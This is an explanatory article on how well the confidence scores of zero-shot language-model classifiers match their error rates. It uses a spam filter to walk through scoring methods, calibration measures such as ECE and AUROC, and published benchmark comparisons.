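# Do the confidence scores of zero-shot language-model classifiers match their error rates?

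## What a zero-shot classifier is, and when its confidence is right

Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance an email to "spam" or "legitimate". A classifier is usually built by fitting a model to thousands of texts that people have labelled. A zero-shot classifier is a model that assigns texts to classes using only a description of the task, often a single sentence of plain English, with no labelled examples. Many zero-shot classifiers also return a number between 0 and 1 with each label. It is safe to read that number as the chance that the label is right only if the classifier is calibrated, which is different from being accurate.

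A spam filter might receive the message "Your parcel is held at the depot, pay the release fee within 24 hours" and return the label *spam* with P(spam) = 0.93, where P(spam) is the probability that the filter gives to the class "spam". For a colleague's note about Thursday's meeting, the same filter might return the label *legitimate* with P(spam) = 0.04. Its confidence is the probability of the label it chose, which is 0.96 for the colleague's note. With two classes, the confidence is the larger of P(spam) and 1 − P(spam), so it is never below 0.5.

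### What counts as zero-shot

*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) strictly defines a zero-shot classifier as one developed without any labelled data for its classes. The paper contrasts this with a looser definition, in which developers train on some of the classes and only the rest are new. Under the strict definition, the spam filter is zero-shot only if nobody used messages labelled as spam or legitimate to build it.

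For models that take instructions in ordinary language, whether a classifier is zero-shot depends on the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls a prompt zero-shot if it contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. None of these prompts changes the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning, which usually takes thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues warn that "zero-shot" is ambiguous, since some people had applied it to any method that leaves the weights unchanged, even when the prompt contained many examples.

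A zero-shot classifier may still have trained on labelled data or on spam. Developers commonly put language models through instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks with known answers. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes a model, FLAN, whose developers grouped datasets by type of task, held one group back for testing and trained the model on all the others. "Zero-shot" there means that the tuning did not include the tested type of task. Before any tuning, models train on enormous text collections, which may also contain test data. In *BTZSC*, a benchmark for zero-shot classifiers, Aarab (2026) excluded models whose documentation lists the test datasets as training targets, but concedes that undocumented overlap may remain. Public spam collections have been online for more than twenty years, so a spam filter tested on them may use a model that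 was also trained on them.

### Three ways to build the filter

A generative model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word piece. To use it as a spam filter, a user writes a prompt that contains the message, the two permitted labels and a request to choose one. The user then either reads the label from the generated text or compares the probabilities of the two labels as continuations of the prompt. The confidence score for the label can be obtained in several ways, which do not always give the same value.

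The entailment method uses BERT, a smaller kind of model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole text at once and does not generate text. Yin and colleagues trained it on sentence pairs in which people had marked whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis. They reduced the marks to two, "entailment" and "non-entailment". To classify a text, they use it as the premise and turn each label into a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports", or the same sentence with a dictionary definition in place of the label. For the spam filter, the hypothesis could be "this message is spam", and the probability of entailment serves as P(spam). The method counts as zero-shot because the training pairs are labelled for entailment and not for spam.

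Fine-tuned BERT starts from the same network but is not zero-shot. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two training steps. Pre-training hides 15% of the word pieces in unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles and adjusts the network until it predicts them well. Fine-tuning adds one output layer and adjusts all the weights on labelled examples of the task. For two classes and the smaller of the two published models, the new layer has 2 × 768 weights, compared with about 110 million existing ones. Each label is just a position in that layer, so the classifier never uses the word "spam" as a label and learns about the class only from the examples. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, for instance, fine-tuned BERT on 26,202 labelled emails to compare it with Claude and GPT models that received only a prompt. When a table lists "BERT" next to "GPT", it is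 worth checking whether BERT was fine-tuned, because the name is used for both zero-shot and trained classifiers.

Aarab's benchmark also includes embedding models, which turn the text and each label description into vectors and pick the label whose vector is nearest to the text's, and rerankers, which score label descriptions against a text much as a search engine scores documents against a query. Jev, a commercial classifier that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, generates no text and returns probabilities directly. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) give it spam detection as a single yes/no question, so P(yes) is the probability it assigns to spam.

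In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) recommend zero-shot classification where labelled data are scarce or expensive, or where the classes change so often that a trained classifier would need constant retraining. They do not present it as the best method in general. Spam fits the description fairly well, since its senders change their wording to get past filters.

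### When a confidence is right

A single confidence score cannot be right or wrong by itself. If the filter returns *spam* with confidence 0.8 and the message turns out to be legitimate, that is what should happen one time in five. The test applies to groups of answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition, which in words is that among 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. As a formula, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

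P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

A filter's confidence can be too high or too low. If the filter labels 100 messages with confidence 0.95 and 80 of the labels are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If it labels 100 messages with confidence 0.6 and 75 are right, it is underconfident by the same amount. The same filter can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Guo and colleagues add that perfect calibration is unattainable in practice, and that no finite sample can verify it exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share the same value. The usual measures therefore group similar scores.

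Whether a classifier is calibrated also depends on which probability one checks. Suppose the filter labels 100 messages as spam and 100 as legitimate, all with confidence 0.9. If 80 of the spam labels and all 100 of the legitimate labels are right, then 90% of the 200 answers are right, and the confidence is perfectly calibrated. But P(spam) is miscalibrated, because 80% of the messages were spam where it was 0.9 and none were where it was 0.1. The error in P(spam) is the one that matters to someone whose mail the filter blocks.

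### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Accuracy is the share of messages that get the right label. Discrimination is how well a score ranks one group above another, such as spam above legitimate mail or right answers above wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy and discrimination are both easy to confuse with calibration. Three invented filters, each run on the same 50 spam and 50 legitimate messages, show how a classifier can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Each filter labels a message as spam if P(spam) is at least 0.5.

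| Filter | P(spam) returned | Accuracy | Ranking of spam above legitimate mail | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.99 or 0.01, on the wrong side for 5 spam and 5 legitimate messages | 90% | Good | Poor: confidence 0.99, right 90% of the time |
| Timid | 0.40 for every spam, 0.30 for every legitimate message | 50% | Perfect | Poor: every message at 0.40 is spam |
| Flat | 0.50 for every message | 50% | None | Perfect: half the messages at 0.50 are spam |

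Most people would install Blunt, which separates spam from legitimate mail well. But its confidence is always 0.99, so nobody can use its scores to find its ten mistakes. Timid looks useless with a cutoff of 0.5, but lowering the cutoff to 0.35 eliminates its mistakes. Flat is perfectly calibrated but worthless as a filter, which is a good reason not to choose a filter on calibration alone.

Medical statisticians have long had to deal with the same separation between ranking cases well and estimating their probabilities accurately. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, point out that a model can rank patients well while its risk estimates are too high for all of them. For example, a model that strongly overestimates the chance of a live birth after fertility treatment gives couples false hope, even if it ranks them well, and they may decide on treatment because of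 the figure. Ranking is enough to decide who comes first, but a decision about one couple, or one message, also needs an accurate probability.

### The share of spam in the inbox

Half the messages in the table above are spam, but the share in real inboxes may differ. The base rate is the share of messages that are actually spam, and changing it affects several common measures of a filter in different ways. Here is an example of an invented filter applied to 1,000 messages with a base rate of 10%.

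| | Flagged as spam | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of spam that the filter flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it flags (18 of 900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam (90 of 108, or 83%). Accuracy is (90 + 882) / 1,000, or 97.2%, but a filter that flags nothing would still reach 90%.

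If the base rate falls to 1% while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the filter flags 9 of 10 spam messages and about 20 of 990 legitimate ones. Precision drops from 83% to roughly 31%, while accuracy rises slightly, to 97.9%. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) also shows precision falling in an example with 20 cases. When the mix changes from 10 positives and 10 negatives to 5 positives and 15 negatives, precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33, but accuracy, recall and the false-positive rate do not change.

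A change in the base rate also harms calibration. Van Calster and colleagues list this among the common causes of poor calibration, since a model developed where a disease is common will tend to overestimate the risk where it is rare. The size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose P(spam) is calibrated at a base rate of 10%, so messages scored 0.80 have 4:1 odds of being spam. If the base rate falls to 1%, the overall odds of spam fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. If spam and legitimate mail otherwise look as they did before, the odds for the messages scored 0.80 fall by the same factor, to 4:11. Only about 27% of them are then spam, but the filter still returns 0.80. A zero-shot filter is at risk of this error from the start, because a bare task description doesn't include how much of a particular inbox is spam.

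### What the number decides

The score matters because people act on it. Bista and colleagues describe four increasingly strong responses to an email: clear it automatically, send it to an analyst, escalate it to a specialist, or block it without human involvement. In their example, a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, gets about 500 false alarms a day at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 750 at 1.5%. At 90% recall, the team would also flag 450 real phishing emails, so more than half of the emails its analysts open would be harmless even at the lower false-positive rate.

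Where to set the cut depends on what mistakes cost. An early treatment is *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, which takes blocking a legitimate message to be λ times as costly as letting a spam message through. If p is P(spam), blocking has an expected cost of λ(1 − p) and passing has an expected cost of p. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when p exceeds λ / (1 + λ). *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail* connects λ with what happens to the message afterwards:

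- If the filter merely flags the message as possible spam, λ = 1 and the cut is 0.5.
- If it blocks the message and the sender has to post it again, λ = 9 and the cut is 0.9.
- If it deletes the message at once, λ = 999 and the cut is 0.999.

The same reasoning applies to deciding when to hand a ticket to a person. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) assigns illustrative costs of 0 to a correct automatic decision, 1 to human handling and 5 to a wrong automatic decision. If p is now the chance that the label is right, the expected cost of acting automatically is 5(1 − p), which is no higher than the cost of human handling when p is at least 0.80.

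All of these rules depend on p being a true probability. Suppose an overconfident filter returns confidence 0.85 on messages where it is right 60% of the time. Under Gupta's rule, the filter acts on these messages at an expected cost of 5 × 0.4 = 2 per message, twice the cost of asking a person. Deletion requires even more accurate probabilities. If P(spam) is 0.999 but only 99% of such messages are spam, a gap of less than one percentage point, the expected cost of deleting a message is about ten times that of letting it through.

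Anyone who has labelled messages can do without calibration by trying different cutoffs and keeping the one whose errors do the least harm. Timid could become a perfect filter this way, since good discrimination is sufficient for choosing a cutoff. But a user who chose a zero-shot classifier for lack of labelled messages can't test cutoffs and has to take the confidence scores at face value. Calibration matters most for this user, and is also hardest to check because there are no labels to compare the scores with.

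### Whose uncertainty?

So far a probability of 0.6 has meant that the filter is wrong four times in ten. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, observe that researchers also read such numbers in another way, as the share of people who would choose the label. The two readings call for different tests. The chance of error is a matter of averages over many messages, as in the definition of calibration above. The share of people has to match for each individual message x:

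P(a person gives x the label k) = the probability that the model gives to k for x.

Suppose a recipient signed up for a shop's newsletter years ago, and 60 of 100 people would call it spam. If the filter returns P(spam) = 0.60, its confidence exactly matches the share of people who would call the message spam. But most datasets record a single label per message, and if that label is the majority's, it is "spam". Over a hundred such newsletters, the filter would be right every time with a confidence of 0.60, so it would count as badly underconfident.

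The usual explanations of calibration do little to distinguish the two. Baan and colleagues quote one that says an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time, and note that "event" could mean that the model's answer is correct or that a person picks the class. Cook and Song suspect that ambiguity in the task accounts for more of the uncertainty in classification than missing knowledge does, which would make the newsletter a typical hard case. Baan and colleagues would use the model's distribution only for variation among people and estimate the chance of error separately. But for a filter that blocks mail, the cost rules depend on the chance that the label is wrong, and that is the only one of the two that a dataset with one label per message can test.

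## How a confidence score is obtained from a model

The filter described earlier assigned a P(spam) of 0.93 to the message about the parcel held at the depot. A user can get such a number from a generative model in five ways, and a sixth method uses a BERT-based entailment model. The methods often give different values for the same message, even with the same model. The values below for the parcel message are invented to show the arithmetic.

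### Reading the label probabilities

The simplest method needs one prompt, ending with "Answer:", and compares the probabilities of the two labels as the next token (a word or word piece). Suppose the model gives 0.62 to "spam" and 0.02 to "legitimate". The other 0.36 goes to openings such as "This" or a formatting mark, which belong to neither label. The user ignores them and rescales the two label probabilities so that they sum to one:

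P(spam) = 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.02) = 0.97

With more labels, the user divides each label's probability by the sum over all permitted labels. Providers usually return logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities (here −0.48 and −3.91), so the user has to exponentiate them first. The rescaling can distort the score, especially when the model gives little probability to any permitted label.

This method works only if each label begins with a different token. Developers often ensure this by replacing the labels with letters, so that the model answers "A" for spam and "B" for legitimate. However, Cook and Song point to evidence that language models are biased towards some option letters. Requiring one-word answers can also bias small models. In *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models*, Lin, Liu and Fan (2025) told models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters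 to answer only "Phishing" or "Safe", and the models were strongly biased towards one of the two words regardless of the email. Lin, Liu and Fan therefore had the models write out their reasoning before the answer. The probability of the label then also depends on the reasoning the model happened to write.

### Labels of several tokens

Many labels are longer than one token. Suppose the user calls the classes "spam" and "not spam". For the parcel message, the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "spam" as the first token and 0.10 to "not". After "not", it gives 0.95 to "spam". To combine these numbers, let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be the log-probabilities of a label's n tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Cook and Song compare three ways to compute a score s for a label y:

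- Total log-likelihood: s(y) = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ
- Length-normalised likelihood: s(y) = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / n
- Google's length penalty, borrowed from machine translation: s(y) = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.6

The same formula then turns any of these scores into a probability, with the sum running over all permitted labels y′:

P(y) = exp s(y) / Σ exp s(y′)

A probability tree rescales at every token instead of once at the end. At each position i, it divides the probability of the label's token tᵢ by the total probability of all tokens c that a permitted label could have there. It then multiplies the results:

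P(y) = ∏ᵢ [ p(tᵢ) / Σ p(c) ]

The four rules give these results for the parcel message. Cook and Song also score the marker that ends the answer, which the example leaves out.

| Rule | Weight of "spam" | Weight of "not spam" | P(spam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | 0.600 | 0.095 | 0.86 |
| Length-normalised | 0.600 | 0.308 | 0.66 |
| Google's length penalty | 0.600 | 0.117 | 0.84 |
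| Probability tree | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.86 |

Total likelihood penalizes long labels, because every extra token multiplies the label's probability by a number below one. Dividing the log-likelihood by the label's length offsets this but can overcorrect. "Spam" is the only permitted token after "not", so its probability of 0.95 there provides almost no evidence about the message. It still raises the average for "not spam", which lowers P(spam) to 0.66.

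To fix this, Cook and Song score only the decision tokens, which are the tokens where the permitted labels diverge. In the example, that leaves only the first token, and all the rules give the same score, 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86. Skipping the other tokens also cut the number of decoding steps by 88% to 96% on the three datasets with the most labels.

Lin and colleagues also used length normalisation, in their case to detect phishing. They fine-tuned three small models and, in one set-up, accepted the answer of the model with the highest confidence. They calculated confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the output, which is the exponential of the length-normalised score above. Because their models write an explanation along with the verdict, a mean over the whole output also reflects how predictable the explanation's wording is.

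### Asking whether the answer is true

P(True) takes two prompts. In reply to the first, the model labels the parcel message *spam*. The second prompt repeats the task, the message and the answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The user then reads the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. If they are 0.70 and 0.05, then

P(True) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05) = 0.93

Since the label was *spam*, P(spam) is also 0.93. If the label had been *legitimate*, P(spam) would have been 1 − 0.93 = 0.07. In Cook and Song's version, the second prompt attributes the answer to "an annotator", so nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer was the model's own.

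Computing P(True) doesn't change the original label, so accuracy stays the same. P(True) can fall below 0.5, as when the model labels a message *spam* and then gives "False" a higher probability than "True". With two classes, a score below 0.5 favors the other label. With more classes, it only shows that the chosen label is doubtful, because P(True) gives no probabilities for the other labels.

### Writing out a confidence

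A user who sees only text can ask the model to write its confidence next to the label. This is called verbalised confidence. For the parcel message, the reply might be *spam, 95%*. The model generates this number as text, so it may not match the probability that the model gave to the token "spam".

Cook and Song put the confidence before the label in some prompts and after it in others. They also replaced the percentage with five verbal grades, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", which they counted as 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. If the model answers *spam, very confident*, the parcel message gets a confidence score of 0.80.

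The model can also write a probability for every label. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, asked the model to work out a label, then a confidence, then the full distribution, and to print only the distribution. For the parcel message, it might print 0.95 for *spam* and 0.05 for *legitimate*. Some models wrote probabilities that did not sum to one, and some refused to label certain texts.

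Confidence scores that a model writes out tend to be coarse. A five-grade scale allows only five values, and models often give percentages as round numbers, so GPT-4o or Claude may use only 10 or 11 different values.

### Sampling and counting

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A user can run the prompt ten times, take the most common label, and use its share of the runs as the confidence. If nine runs return *spam* and one returns *legitimate*, P(spam) is 0.90. Ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one, and the resulting confidence can only be a multiple of 0.10.

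The share also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Cook and Song used T = 0.5, which squares the probabilities. If the model gives 0.80 to "spam" and 0.20 to "legitimate", sampling returns "spam" with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. The chance that all ten runs return "spam" is then about 55%, and in that case the user sees a confidence of 100% although the model's probability was 0.80.

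### Using the probability of entailment

The entailment method, which Yin and colleagues used with BERT, takes the parcel message as the premise and "this message is spam" as the hypothesis. BERT's output layer returns one number for "entailment" and one for "non-entailment", say 2.1 and −0.4. The probability of entailment depends on the difference between them:

P(spam) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.5)) = 0.92

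The user may also test the hypothesis "this message is legitimate". The model scores each hypothesis separately, so the two probabilities need not sum to one. If the spam hypothesis gets 0.92 and the legitimate one gets 0.20, rescaling them to sum to one gives P(spam) = 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.20) = 0.82. Both 0.92 and 0.82 are reasonable confidence scores to take from the same model.

### Cook and Song's comparison

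Cook and Song tested the first five methods under the same conditions in November 2026. They used eleven open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters: three versions of Google's Gemma 4, two of Meta's Llama 3.2, and six models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 3 and 3.5 series. None reasoned before answering.

The five datasets have between 3 and 151 labels. In FEVER, the model classifies evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or leaving it open (3 labels). It classifies film reviews by sentiment in SST-5 (5 labels) and forum posts by topic in 20 Newsgroups (20 labels). In Banking77 and CLINC150, it classifies messages by what the customer or user wants (77 and 151 labels).

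The table gives averages over the datasets and nine of the models, leaving out the two Llama models, which made far more errors than the rest. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Lower is better for the other two measures. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of similar scores, and the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

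| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, counted as 100% confident | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Percentage before the label | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.217 | 0.241 |
| Percentage after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Verbal grade before the label | 0.721 | 0.606 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Verbal grade after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
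| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Total log-likelihood | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Length-normalised | 0.723 | 0.759 | 0.213 | 0.227 |
| Length-normalised, decision tokens only | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
| Google's length penalty | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.208 | 0.222 |
| Probability tree | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Letters instead of labels | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

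The choice of method hardly affects accuracy, except that replacing the labels with letters lowers it by 3 to 6 percentage points. The choice has a much larger effect on how well the scores identify errors. Methods based on token probabilities have an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for written confidence and sampling. A token-based score is therefore the better choice for a filter that sends its least certain messages to a person.

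Verbal grades have the lowest average ECE, but their lead is less secure than it looks. Cook and Song tested which methods differed significantly from the best-ranked one on each measure. On ECE, neither the verbal grades nor the length-normalised scores on decision tokens did.

Some failures also don't show up in the averages. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.786 with Qwen 3 32B but only 0.473 with Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, so that model's wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than its right ones. The output format can also matter. When Gemma 4 E4B had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, length normalisation over all tokens reduced its accuracy to 0.508, from 0.715 when it chose the most probable token at each step.

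### How grades can be better calibrated and worse at finding errors

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while ECE depends on their values, so a model can do much better on one than on the other. For example, Gemma 4 31B labelled 80% of the texts correctly, and its total-likelihood scores had an ECE of 0.192, close to the 0.199 that would result from giving every answer a confidence of 100%. If the scores were too high throughout, they averaged about 0.99. Their AUROC was still 0.763, because the small differences among these high scores helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

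The same model's verbal grades, written after the label, had an ECE of 0.107 and an AUROC of 0.673. Grades can do well on ECE partly because "very confident" counts as 80%, which is close to the models' accuracy on these datasets. If a model is right on 72 of 100 messages and grades every answer "very confident", its ECE is only 0.08, better than any average in the table, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all the grades are the same. On a dataset where the model was right 97% of the time, the same grades would be 17 points too low.

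Cook and Song think grades rank answers worse than percentages mainly because there are so few grades. AUROC counts a right and a wrong answer with the same grade as half a success, so ties pull it towards 0.5. But this explains only a small part of the gap between written and token-based scores. When the confidence comes after the label, switching from grades to percentages raises AUROC from 0.636 to 0.658, well short of the 0.76 for token-based scores. The written number seems to leave out much of the information in the token probabilities.

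Some token-based scores both rank well and are well calibrated. Qwen 3.5 9B, with length-normalised scores on decision tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.793 and an ECE of 0.053. Of the combinations of full-size model and method that Cook and Song single out, this one had the lowest ECE. Averaging the same model's scores over all tokens instead barely changed the ranking (AUROC 0.792) but made the calibration much worse (ECE 0.328).

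Jev 1.13.0, the commercial classifier that returns probabilities directly, had an accuracy of 0.788, an AUROC of 0.801, an ECE of 0.086 and a Brier score of 0.134 on the same datasets. Gemma 4 31B was more accurate, at up to 0.803, and Qwen 3.5 9B matched Jev's AUROC with one scoring rule, but no single combination beat Jev on both accuracy and AUROC. The comparison slightly favours the open-weight models because Cook and Song picked the best of many combinations after seeing the results.

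All five datasets have more than two labels, so the figures do not apply directly to a choice between spam and legitimate mail. With two labels that start with different tokens, many of the differences between scoring rules disappear. Cook and Song also used only one prompt per method and dataset, all in English.

Wang and colleagues tested written probabilities on a binary task, classifying about 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative. The ECE was 0.037 for Claude 2, 0.052 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.034 for the open-weight Mixtral 8×7B. These figures are much lower than those in the table, but the task was easy. All three models were right on 93% to 94% of the reviews, so reporting 100% confidence every time would have given an ECE of only 0.06 to 0.07.

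### The case for written confidence

The idea of asking the model for its confidence owes much to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). They tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Such models are further trained on human ratings of their answers, and earlier work suggested that this harms the calibration of their token probabilities. They found that the confidence the models stated in writing was usually better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities, often with half the ECE or less.

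Much of the gain came from asking the model for several guesses, each with a probability, and keeping the most probable one. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on the science questions.

| Model | Answer probability, from samples | Written, one guess | Written, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
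| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

With one guess, the GPT models improved only a little, and both Claude models got worse. On the trivia questions, a single guess was enough to cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.078 to 0.024. Having the model reason step by step before giving its confidence did not help. A spam filter has only two possible guesses, so the closest equivalent is to ask for a probability for each label, as Wang and colleagues did.

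Tian and colleagues also tried verbal expressions of confidence such as "likely", which they converted to numbers in two ways. One used a survey of 123 people, and the other used the model's actual accuracy for each expression on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on the science questions, ECE was 0.148 with the survey numbers and 0.028 with the accuracy numbers. The calibration of a verbal expression therefore depends heavily on the number assigned to it, and finding a good number requires labelled examples.

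Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that written confidence can beat confidence estimated by sampling. Many providers did not offer token probabilities, so they ran each question ten times and counted how often the most common answer came up. Cook and Song found similar results, with written percentages doing better than ten samples on both AUROC and ECE. Wang and colleagues describe the 2023 paper as showing that written confidence beats token probabilities, but Tian and colleagues did not read those probabilities directly, so their results don't show whether doing so would have worked better than written confidence.

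### Which models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read all its token probabilities and use any of the methods. With a hosted model, the available methods depend on what the provider's interface returns.

OpenAI's strongest models of autumn 2026 do not return token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. Under the general rule in OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop any request for logprobs unless they set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so under this rule their token probabilities are available when reasoning is off. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2.

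Even where OpenAI supports logprobs, they have not always worked. To rescale over two labels, users need the probabilities of both, so they must request alternatives to the chosen token. In spring 2026, users in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's probability, but that requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. One of these users later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but not from GPT-5.4 mini. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels got empty lists of logprobs whenever the output had to follow a fixed format. Testing the exact request before building a filter around it can catch such failures.

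In October, OpenAI also released a Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to turn texts and images into "typed answers". This resembles classification, but the changelog does not mention probabilities.

The evidence on Claude and Gemini is older. Tian and colleagues in 2023 and Wang and colleagues in 2024 both worked with Claude without token probabilities. In the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a reply confirmed that they were not yet supported. That exchange concerned only the interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, not Google's own. This evidence does not show what either company's models return in late 2026, so anyone planning to use a token-based score will need to check the current documentation.

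Someone who wants to build the spam filter on GPT-6 Astra can get a confidence score by asking the model to write one or by running the prompt repeatedly at the default temperature. In Cook and Song's test, these methods were the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models in that test were much smaller than Astra and did not reason, so Astra's written confidence may well be better. The alternative is to use a model such as GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off, which may make more mistakes but could make them easier to find.

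## How the match between confidence and accuracy is measured

The usual measures of calibration and ranking can give conflicting results for the same filter. For example, suppose a spam filter scores twenty messages using only four different values of P(spam), and a person then checks which messages are spam.

| P(spam) | Messages | Spam among them | Share of spam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
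| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the filter labels 16 of the 20 messages correctly.

### The reliability diagram, ECE and maximum calibration error

A reliability diagram plots this table, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share of spam on the vertical axis. A calibrated filter's points lie on the diagonal. Here all four points lie below it, so P(spam) is too high throughout.

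The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each group m, let nₘ be the number of messages, sₘ the average score and oₘ the observed share of spam. With N messages in total,

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |oₘ − sₘ|

For the twenty messages, this gives (8 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.15) / 20 = 0.12.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any group, here 0.20. It doesn't depend on the group's size, so it can move in the opposite direction from ECE. When Wang and colleagues corrected the written probabilities of Claude 3 Sonnet on film reviews, ECE fell from 0.052 to 0.010 but MCE rose from 0.450 to 0.525. The group with the 0.525 gap can't have held more than about 2% of the reviews, or it would have pushed ECE above 0.010 by itself.

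### ECE on the chosen label and ECE on P(spam)

ECE can also compare the filter's confidence in its chosen label with the share of labels that are right. In the example, the filter is right on 11 of the 12 labels it chose with confidence 0.9 and 5 of the 8 it chose with confidence 0.7. This version of ECE is (12 × 0.017 + 8 × 0.075) / 20 = 0.04, a third of the ECE on P(spam).

The difference arises because errors can cancel. In the first section's example, P(spam) was 0.9 for 100 messages, of which 80 were spam. It was 0.1 for another 100, of which none were. The overconfident "spam" labels offset the underconfident "legitimate" ones, so the ECE is 0 on the chosen label but 0.1 on P(spam). With two classes and matching groups, the ECE on the chosen label can never be larger than the ECE on P(spam).

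Ferrer and Ramos (2025), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, report both versions of ECE for several real systems. One system judges whether two recordings come from the same speaker, which is true of about 2% of the pairs. Its ECE was 0.018 on the chosen label and 0.086 on the probability of a match. Papers often give the chosen-label version even for two classes, so it is worth checking which version a reported ECE is.

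### What a low ECE can hide

A filter that ignores the messages can have a perfect ECE, like Flat in the first section. If 13.4% of messages are spam and the filter always returns P(spam) = 0.134, its ECE is 0, but its AUROC for separating spam from legitimate mail is 0.5.

A low ECE can also hide large errors on a minority of messages. Suppose a filter labels 900 easy messages correctly with confidence 1.00. It labels another 100 with confidence 0.95, but only 60 of these labels are right. Then

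ECE = (900 × 0 + 100 × 0.35) / 1,000 = 0.035

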